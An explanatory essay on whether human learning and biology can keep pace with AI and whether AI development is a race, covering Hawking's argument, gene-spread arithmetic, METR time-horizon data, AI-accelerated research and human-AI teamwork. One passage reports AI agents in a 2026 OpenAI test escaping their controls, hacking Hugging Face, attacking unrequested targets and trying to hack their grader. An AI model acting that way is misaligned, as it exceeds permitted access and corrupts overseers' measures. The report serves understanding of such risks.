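# Can Humans Keep Pace with AI, and Is AI Development an Arms Race?

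## What it means to keep pace and what it means to race

In a BBC interview broadcast on 2 December 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could end the human race, Rappler reported. He had been asked about an upgrade to the system he used to speak, which contained a basic form of AI. Hawking said such primitive forms had already proved very useful, but he feared a machine that could match or surpass people, because it would take off on its own and redesign itself faster and faster. Ingram's account for Imperial College London quotes him as saying that humans were "limited by slow biological evolution" and so "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

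People still argue that humans change at the slow rates of biology and so cannot keep up with machines that improve in months. They now tend to add that AI development will continue whatever anyone thinks of it, because the companies and governments behind it are in a race and none can risk stopping. Each claim combines several others, some of which have much better evidence than the rest.

### Hawking's argument in steps

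Hawking's remark takes two sentences. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People can build an AI that equals or surpasses them in intelligence.
2. That AI could improve its own design without human help, at an ever faster rate.
3. People improve only through biological evolution, which is slow.
4. If two parties compete and one improves much faster, it displaces the other.
5. So an AI of this kind would displace people.

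Hawking defended the first premise in a later book chapter, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*. He saw no significant difference between how an earthworm's brain works and how a computer works, and no difference in kind between an earthworm's brain and a person's. He concluded that computers can, in principle, emulate or exceed human intelligence. To estimate when this would happen, he relied on Moore's Law, the observation that computers double their speed and memory about every eighteen months. If that continued, he expected computers to overtake people at some point in the next hundred years.

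The second premise describes what researchers now call recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems better. Hawking also used a different argument, Moore's Law, in which human engineers do the work and the doubling time stays the same. When machines do the work, the doubling time may shrink. Hawking credited the idea of recursive self-improvement to the mathematician Irving Good, writing in 1965, and it now has the attention of people who build AI systems. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

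Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that this "is starting to happen" across the industry. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he is well placed to know but also has a stake in the matter. There is some outside support in a Daily Maverick column, *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026). It reports that the research organisation METR examined internal evidence from Anthropic and estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous rate. METR's researchers thought AI-assisted research probably explained most of the speed-up. But helping human researchers is different from carrying on without them, and the columnist saw no evidence yet of a self-sustaining cycle. Limits on computing power and the need for good judgement about which research to pursue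 could slow such a cycle.

Hawking's third premise is false as worded, and he did not really hold it. In the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, he said that genetic engineering could "improve the human race", though it would take about 18 years for anyone to see the benefits. If computer speed and memory double every 18 months, they will double twelve times, a roughly 4,000-fold gain, before the first improved child has grown up. That gain is less alarming than it looks because speed and memory are not intelligence. The upgrade Hawking was demonstrating that week also let him speak and write twice as fast as before, without any help from evolution.

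The fourth premise leaves the most unstated. A car is faster than its driver but does not displace him. Faster improvement threatens people only if the machine's goals conflict with theirs and they can no longer correct it. Hawking addressed this in his chapter with the example of an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric scheme, without any malice toward the ants. He worried about a very competent machine with the wrong goals. That worry may be reasonable, but it is about goals and control, and comparing speeds cannot show that it is correct.

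The five steps also lack any premise about why people would keep building such a machine once they saw where it led.

### Three meanings of "keeping pace"

Someone who says people cannot keep pace with AI may mean that people cannot match its abilities, that they cannot stay in control of it, or that they cannot adapt society to it in time.

Keeping pace with AI can mean matching its ability, and mathematics gives an example. In 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that claimed to solve 377 open mathematical questions. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* describes a friend of the columnist, a tenured professor of mathematics, who is taking a year off to study AI safety and wonders whether his profession has a future. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is now surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain".

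Superintelligence, at the far end of this scale, means AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced in November 2026 that it "is arriving". He was reacting to an unverified claim by a mathematician at Anthropic to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help. Donald Trump said in July 2025 that he could not stand the word "artificial", according to CBS News' *White House unveils U.S. strategic plan on AI. Here's what it includes*. Since September 2026 his government has used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so a White House document that uses the term may well concern ordinary chatbots. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* explains that Wang meant the technical sense.

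People can lose control of AI systems well before they fall behind them in general ability. The standard example dates from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents, AI programs that use tools and take many steps without fresh instructions. The agents got around their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, they attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could take over much of the internet. The Daily Maverick columnist urges caution about extrapolating, because the test ran with reduced safeguards. Still, people temporarily lost control of systems that were nowhere near superintelligence.

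People can also fall behind a machine in ability without losing control of it, as they have with pocket calculators, which multiply faster than anyone can. Hawking shifts from ability to control when he says that people "couldn't compete" and so "would be superseded".

Schools, employers, courts and legislatures all have to adapt in time. The Daily Maverick columnist complains that most plans assume workers will retrain and firms will adjust, as if they had decades to do it. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimates a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate virtually all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, though the columnist concedes that the group's models may well be wrong. Society has to adapt to AI in use, and use lags behind invention, which gives society some time. Mint's columnist observes that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly, and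 that his own bank has yet to produce a chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer.

### Four human clocks

Hawking named one rate of human change. There are at least four, and they differ enormously.

*Genetic change* is the slowest. It happens over generations, which last 25 to 30 years in humans, and a noticeable change across a population usually takes thousands of years or more. According to Rambler's *Ученые*, a Russian news report on an article in *Science China Information Sciences*, the human brain reached about its present size some 300,000 years ago, and its basic structure has changed little since. The article contrasts this with AI systems that developers rework in months and sometimes weeks.

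The delay in Hawking's remark about genetic engineering is the roughly two decades a child takes to grow up. However quickly a laboratory can alter an embryo, no one benefits until the child is an adult.

*Individual learning* takes minutes for a fact and years for a profession. The brain learns through slow, local changes in the connections between nerve cells, but a person can learn a great deal in the time a company takes to release a few new models.

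*Culture and institutions* change over years to decades. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. In only four years, he writes, AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. China has rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, but still had no comprehensive AI law in December 2026.

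Together these make up the natural rate of human development, meaning how fast people change without deliberate biological enhancement. Hawking's argument looks strongest on the genetic clock, but that clock is the least relevant for most purposes, because people can pass laws and learn to audit AI companies without larger brains. Genes may well set the limit on whether people can match superintelligence by unaided thinking. For control, and for adapting society in time, the relevant clocks are learning and institutions.

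### The claim that nobody can slow down

The second claim gives a reason, missing from Hawking's argument, why people would keep building a dangerous machine. On this view, anyone who stopped would lose to a rival who continued.

In the United States, the rival is usually China. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by stating that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, argued that "every month counts" because the American lead over China was only six to nine months, as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge. Qi (2026) reported his remark in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*,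 along with the view of Chinese experts that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing down want to contain China. Three months later, Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises Beijing on AI strategy, responded to the American calls for restraint by saying "Development is paramount", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

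AI development involves two contests. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, compete for customers, investors and the technical lead. States, chiefly the US and China, compete for economic and military power over each other. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of firms in an outright race for market share and investor cash. Mint's columnist adds a motive that has little to do with money: the heads of the leading companies do not trust one another with the power that very capable AI would bring. The distinction between the two contests matters for any remedy because a government can bind every company on its territory by law, but nobody can legislate for both the US and China.

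In a race, each party tries to get somewhere first. Not every race is an arms race, in which rivals build up their military power mainly in response to each other. Hawking kept the two apart, using "arms race" for autonomous weapons, which he treated as a near-term problem separate from machines that redesign themselves.

The claim that nobody can slow down depends on a rival carrying on regardless and gaining something lasting by doing so. Many in the industry believe that the first company with a fully self-improving model would pull permanently ahead. Mint's columnist doubts this, since the lead has changed hands regularly and a winner might stay in front for only a month or two. Taken literally, the claim is already false. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both said in late 2026 that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months. Altman added that this had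 put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. A company or country can therefore hold back, but doing so puts it at a disadvantage that may grow the longer it does so alone.

### Where the two claims meet

If natural human development is too slow to keep pace with AI, people could try to speed themselves up, slow AI down, or find ways to govern systems they cannot match.

Hawking was interested in speeding people up through genetic engineering and by connecting brains to computers. The *Science China Information Sciences* article likewise proposes using technology to develop human abilities faster than natural selection does. But with any method that works through embryos, the children have to grow up first, so it would help only if the machines took decades to arrive or somebody slowed their development.

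Slowing AI development conflicts directly with racing to build it. Governing AI does too, though less obviously, because testing and supervision take time, and competitors can use that time to get ahead. Competition can even cause harm by itself, without any AI starting out hostile to humans. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes two hypothetical states run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to its people's every pleasure. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it grows stronger, might conquer the first, and might eventually dispense with its own people too.

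The claim that humans cannot keep pace with AI and the claim that AI development is an arms race therefore depend on each other. People's slow biology matters much less if they can govern systems they cannot match, and can do so with few resources. And if rivals can agree to slow down, people can choose how fast AI develops.

Amodei wants "pacing", meaning slower gains in capability so that safety work can catch up. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* examines that limit closely. 80,000 Hours put the lead at about six and a half months, so on Amodei's terms an American slowdown would currently provide roughly a quarter to half of the time he wants.

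ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a US slowdown would slow Chinese AI too, because Chinese developers keep close partly by learning from American models. Without that help, they would be some 13 to 14 months behind. Qian doubts that a bigger lead would make the US willing to slow down. In Washington, several people told Qian that the US should get further ahead first and would then feel comfortable slowing down, but none had a clear answer when asked how far ahead would be enough.

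## Why biological evolution is slower than machine development

Each round of biological evolution takes a whole generation. Some people have more surviving children than others, and any genes that helped them do so become slightly more common in the next generation. Geneticists can calculate how much change this permits.

### How fast one gene spreads

Take a single new mutation that helps its carriers. The time it needs to spread through a whole population is approximately

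generations = 2 ln(N) / s

where N is the number of people, ln is the natural logarithm and s is the advantage. If carriers have 1.03 times as many children as everyone else, s is 0.03.

The formula comes from compound growth. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at about 1 to N, with a single carrier, and grows by a factor of roughly 1 + s each generation. The gene has nearly taken over when one non-carrier remains, which makes the ratio about N to 1. The ratio must therefore grow N²-fold, which takes ln(N²)/s generations, or 2 ln(N)/s.

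The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) calculates in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* that a mutation with a 3 per cent reproductive advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or roughly 20,000 years in humans. A population five times as large needs only 875 generations, because the time grows with the logarithm of population size. The size of the advantage matters far more. Three per cent is already large for a mutation, and one with a 1 per cent advantage needs 2,763 generations, or some 70,000 to 80,000 years, to spread through a population of a million.

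All this assumes that the gene spreads at all. Its first few carriers may die young or happen to have no children, and the chance that it survives this stage is only about 2s, or 6 per cent here. Yudkowsky estimates that in a population of a million, a particular mutation might turn up once in a hundred generations. On those figures, the average wait for a copy that takes hold is about 1,700 generations, longer than the spread itself. In today's population of eight billion, the same mutation should arise many times in every generation, which removes most of the wait but does not shorten the spread.

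Abilities that need several new genes take even longer to evolve. If gene B helps only people who already have gene A, selection can hardly favour B until A is common, so the genes spread one after another, each over about a thousand generations. Yudkowsky estimates that a new complex adaptation takes several million years.

### How fast a trait with many genes can shift

The single-gene calculation is somewhat unfair to evolution. Thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects, influence traits such as height or intelligence, and people already carry them in different combinations. Selection can shift the average of such a trait straight away, without waiting for new mutations. Animal breeders predict the shift with what geneticists call the breeder's equation:

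R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the parents' average minus the whole population's average, counting each parent once per child. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation between people that comes from the added-up effects of their genes. R is the resulting change in the children's average.

Suppose the trait is a test score with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points, h² is 0.5, and parents average 3 points above the population, so S is 3. Then R is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5 points per generation. At that rate, the average would rise by a full standard deviation in ten generations, or 250 to 300 years. That is far quicker than 20,000 years, but the assumptions are generous. For S to reach 3 points, the higher-scoring half of the population would need to have about five children for every three born to the lower-scoring half, in all ten generations.

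Natural selection in Iceland has recently acted against genetic variants associated with more schooling, but slowly. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) used a polygenic score, which sums the small effects of many variants, to predict how much schooling Icelanders get. People with higher scores had children later and had fewer of them. Among about 130,000 people born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. At that pace, a drop of one standard deviation would take a thousand years. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling, so the researchers thought the full genetic component could be falling two to three times as fast.

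The finding covers only one small country in one century, and schooling is not the same as intelligence. The link between schooling and family size also depends on social conditions, such as when women can combine a degree with having children. Those conditions can change within a decade, so the trend is a poor basis for predicting the next thousand years. But the finding does show that selection favours whatever traits go with having more children, and has no tendency to produce people better able to compete with machines.

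### How fast the machines improve

AI developers don't have to wait for a new generation to mature, but they also lack an agreed unit of progress. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled professionals, whom it pays to do self-contained software tasks. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. It therefore measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent runs.

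METR's January 2026 revision put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, from 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025 (METR, 2026). METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its current figures differ somewhat. The growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information on METR's latest update, from November. According to that report, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

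| Reading | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026, trend since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026, trend since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR, January 2026, trend since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update, as relayed by Faisal | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

That spread is wide for a number that forecasters extend years ahead. The early 2026 post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The November reading shows no slowdown so far.

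The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that five points have corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent reliability. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, which roughly fits the later METR trends. Progress also seems to have sped up recently. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April 2026 report that found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics and attributed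 it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Whichever doubling time is right, natural selection had almost no time to act during the period METR's series covers. The whole series runs from 2019 to the end of 2026, less than a third of one human generation. Most of the people alive at the start are still alive, with the genes they had then.

### What a doubling measures

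A doubling of task length need not mean a doubling of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. For tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rises with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold gain. Models passed through this easier range in 2023 and 2024, which probably makes the fastest of METR's January trends look steeper than the underlying progress. The latest models are well past that range, so it does not inflate their gains.

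The horizons are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Systematic error could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. This makes sense because an error that stretches all task lengths equally doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test for an error that grows with task length, which would change it. For example, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for its harder tasks.

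By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because its suite had too few tasks long enough for the best models to fail. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. The models did badly on those that called for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics and code by checking its answers automatically, but they have no such check for whether a research question is worth asking.

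Naam thinks that benchmarks of this sort badly overstate what AI can do at work. Using data from inside two AI companies, he estimated that their models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks would give horizons 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers are new to a task, like new hires, whereas a company's researchers know their own code and may finish the same work up to ten times faster. Adjusting for this still leaves the benchmark horizons three or four times too long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts predicted.

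OpenAI's results look quite different on longer tasks. Its agents completed 23 per cent of tasks needing two to four hours of human work in March and 46 per cent in October, according to its *Research acceleration* update of November. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These results and Naam's can both be true, because an 80 per cent horizon depends on the remaining failures on short, easy jobs. Some of those failures come from vague instructions or broken tools (Naam adjusts for this, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain). Naam's figure is more useful for deciding whether to hand over work without checking it, while OpenAI's is more useful for judging how hard a problem AI can sometimes solve. Even on Naam's account, the machines have improved considerably within a year.

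### Whether circuit speed settles anything

A nerve cell fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor runs through billions of cycles a second, a ratio of around ten million. People who believe machines will overtake humans often cite this difference in hardware, but the ratio does not carry over to thinking, because if it did, machines would have overtaken humans decades ago.

Faster circuits do not make machines proportionally faster at whole tasks. METR finds that AI agents are typically only several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and much of that advantage comes from taking fewer steps. A brain makes up for slow parts by running tens of billions of them at once. Clock speed also can't explain recent progress, since processors run at about the same clock speed as they did twenty years ago, when no computer could write a useful program from a sentence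 of instructions. Circuit speed does affect how much work a machine gets through in a day, and developers can run many copies of a model side by side. But the evolution argument concerns how fast a system improves, not how fast it runs.

### Whether evolution is the right counterpart to AI training

Some writers on AI risk also treat evolution as a precedent. Animals evolved for hundreds of millions of years before a brain that could learn appeared, and human abilities then grew enormously in a few thousand years. On this view, AI training could likewise produce a system that suddenly learns far faster than the training process that made it. These writers call this a "sharp left turn".

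*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, by Quintin Pope, argues that human evolution is not a precedent for a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry over. Humans also pass on knowledge through culture, which Pope estimates is much faster. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while genetic selection takes a single step. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than evolution. These inputs are guesses, but they could be off by a factor of a hundred without changing the conclusion.

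The explosion therefore came from removing one enormous source of waste. Pope sees no comparable waste in AI development. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model and adjust it directly, rather than training billions of learners, deleting them and keeping only a faint statistical trace of which ones did well. This leaves no unused billionfold reserve that could be released all at once.

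A defender of the analogy could reply that AI developers do discard some learning, since a model used by millions of people may lose most of what it worked out with each of them. A system that could keep and pool those lessons would remove a bottleneck similar to the one that culture removed for humans. No one knows how much this would help, and Pope does not rule out a sudden acceleration. He says it could happen if AI came to contribute more to AI research than people do, or if it gathered its own training data. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human case, and he thinks researchers should judge them by experiments on current AI systems rather than by comparison with human evolution.

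Pope's argument weakens the case for using evolution to predict how AI will behave, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic about human genes. Still, it is awkward to use that arithmetic to contrast slow humans with fast machines, because slowly evolving humans have been the ones improving the machines. Yudkowsky's example of something faster than evolution was a human programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Most of the machine progress in METR's charts was also the work of people, using ever more money and chips, and only recursive self-improvement would end this dependence on people.

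### Whether AI progress already feeds on itself

The most detailed evidence is METR's study of Anthropic. Four researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October 2026, examining training data, unreleased models and interviews with staff. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that share very uncertain. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

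Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at the Claude Mythos model, with no other change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, but outsiders cannot test those models.

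There are also rival explanations for the acceleration. METR noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison, and that its index covers only tasks with easily checked answers. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster spending on research inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's claim, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without speeding up the growth of the computing power it uses for training. It is still unclear how much of the speed-up is left for AI to explain after counting those inputs, and the redactions make the question harder to answer.

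Employees' estimates of how much AI raises their productivity vary widely. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their own productivity with the newest model at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and one person's faster coding does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. OpenAI put a better question to 101 of its research staff, asking what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. This implies that six people with agents are worth about ten without, a valuable gain of about 1.7 times.

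OpenAI's other figures also show the use of AI growing much faster than the results. Its agents' working time rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, iXBT reports. Yet OpenAI's index of model capability has risen only about 17 per cent faster than Epoch's longer-run estimate for the field. New research takes months to reach a finished model, so a bigger effect may still come. But agents also spend much of their time on work that was never slowing research down. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", although people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Staff who worked on GPT-6 Astra still attribute its key ideas mostly to people.

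Even a doubling of research speed would not by itself cause runaway progress. Suppose the next doubling of AI capability takes twelve months and each doubling makes research twice as fast, but discoveries get harder to find, so each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. The following doublings would take 9 months, then 6.75, and the infinite series would finish within four years, though some physical limit would stop it first. If research instead became 1.5 times as fast while the work needed doubled, the doublings would take 12, 16 and 21 months, and progress would slow down. The outcome depends on which factor is larger, and nobody has good public measurements of either. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks that would halt progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the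 study.

Many people who work on AI risk nevertheless took the report very seriously. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, as expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but also that the debate most urgently needs far more and better concrete evidence. Her call for better evidence seems the safer guide. AI is probably speeding up AI research, perhaps substantially at Anthropic, but it is unknown whether the gains compound.

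### What slow evolution proves

Human evolution is too slow to keep pace with AI whether METR's time horizons double every three months or every seven, and it would be too slow even if recursive self-improvement never happened. If AI progress slowed to a tenth of its present pace, natural selection would still not have time to adapt people to living alongside more capable machines.

The slowness of biological evolution shows little more than that humans can't keep pace with AI through unaided changes in the gene pool, and very few people think they could. The genes of a programmer in 2026 are practically the same as those of a farmer ten thousand years earlier. The difference in what they can do came from learning and culture, which the calculations in this section leave out.

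## How fast people improve through learning, culture and tools

The main objection to the argument from slow evolution is that people stopped relying on their genes for progress thousands of years ago. Hawking made this objection himself in *Life in the Universe* (1996), 18 years before his BBC interview. He argued that language, and especially writing, had moved human evolution into an "external transmission phase", in which people hand down information in books as well as in DNA.

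### Evolution outside the genes

Hawking estimated that human DNA contains about 100 million bits of useful information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A paperback novel holds perhaps 2 million bits, so a person's genes hold about as much as 50 novels. A national library of five million books holds 100,000 times as much as the genes.

Hawking estimated that useful human DNA has changed by a few million bits in the several million years since humans evolved from apes, or roughly one bit a year. He compared this with the 50,000 new books published in English each year, which contained around 100 billion bits. He conceded that most of this information was garbage, but still thought people were adding useful information to books millions or even billions of times faster than evolution added it to DNA.

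Printed bits are a crude measure of knowledge, since a bad novel counts as much as a surgery textbook. Pope's estimate for culture was far lower, at about 100,000 times the speed of evolution, but by either estimate most human progress does not depend on genetic change.

Each generation starts from what earlier ones worked out and adds to it, a process anthropologists call cumulative culture. An engineer can therefore use calculus without inventing it. The third step of Hawking's 2014 argument, that people improve only through biological evolution, therefore contradicts his own lecture.

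But the lecture also gives a reason to worry, because knowledge now builds up over 50 years or less, while the brains that must absorb it change over hundreds of thousands of years. Hawking calculated that someone reading a book a day would need 15,000 years to finish a national library. In one year that reader would get through less than 1 per cent of the new books in English. People cope by specialising in ever narrower fields, which Hawking expected to become a major limitation. He thought the age of books would be "a very short interlude" before living things or machines began to redesign themselves.

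Developers train language models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the written record that let people improve faster than genetic evolution alone would allow now helps AI as well.

### Limits on a single learner

Every child starts with none of the knowledge their culture has built up over centuries. Most future researchers start school at five or six, finish at about 18, and then spend another seven to ten years on a degree and a doctorate, so they begin independent research at 25 or later. A developer has to train a model only once and can then copy everything it has learned onto more machines, but every physicist has to be trained individually. Adults can retrain much faster because they already have most of what they need, but several generations of AI models still come out in the time it takes to complete a doctorate.

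People's scores on intelligence tests can rise substantially without genetic change. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of young Danish men, cites two large meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) that found average scores rose by about three points a decade over the past century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. It adds 7.5 to 9 points per generation, five or six times the 1.5 points that the breeder's equation gave even with generous assumptions. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, an Austrian study, lists better nutrition around birth, medical care and schooling among the most popular explanations.

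The rise has since slowed, stopped or reversed in several countries. Norwegian conscripts improved until the mid-1990s, when their arithmetic and vocabulary began to decline sharply, according to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*. In 2018 the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg compared Norwegian brothers and found both the rise and the fall within families. Brothers have the same parents, so the decline can't mainly be due to less able parents having more children, and something in the environment must have changed. One possible explanation is that young men now use digital devices for arithmetic and that the vocabulary tests are out of date. A more recent study of the Norwegian armed forces points to changes in how the tests work.

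If the tests are partly responsible, neither the rise nor the fall in scores reliably measures a change in ability. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* repeats a warning that higher scores do not make younger generations "smarter" in practice. Even taken at face value, a gain of three points a decade is slow compared with AI's progress, and better nutrition can't raise scores much further once most children eat well.

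There is also a limit to how quickly people can act on what they know. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister surveyed typing, movement, perception and memory and found rates of about 10 bits a second in all of them. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this figure measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second.

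This figure is a narrow measure because it counts only what changes the outcome of the task. For a typist, it leaves out how hard they press each key, which doesn't affect the text, and the work their brain does to see the page and keep them upright. It also ignores the value of what someone produces. A physicist who spent ten years on an equation that takes two seconds to type would score almost zero. It doesn't count the weeks of work that one sentence to a colleague or an AI agent can set off, either.

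The limit matters more when a person has to follow everything a machine does. Someone who reads every line an AI writes can't work faster than they can read. A direct brain-computer connection might not help much if the slow part is making the next decision rather than transmitting it.

### Two claims about working with AI

People may not have to keep up unaided, because they can use AI themselves. That claim could mean that people with AI do more than people without it, which researchers call *human augmentation*, or that people and AI together do more than either would alone, which researchers call *synergy*.

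Suppose an AI scores 90 on a test and a person scores 60. If the person hands in the AI's answers, the pair scores 90, which is 30 more than the person alone. If next year's AI scores 95, the gain rises to 35. This gain, called augmentation, has grown even though the person contributed nothing in either year. Only synergy, where the pair scores higher than the AI alone, would show that people still improve on the AI's work.

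*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by roughly 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but they did roughly 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The results depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. One group of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design for two quite different tasks:

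| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right on 95 per cent of the bird images and 88 per cent of the hotel reviews. People came close to 95 per cent on the bird images by picking the right answer when they and the AI disagreed. On the hotel reviews, they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

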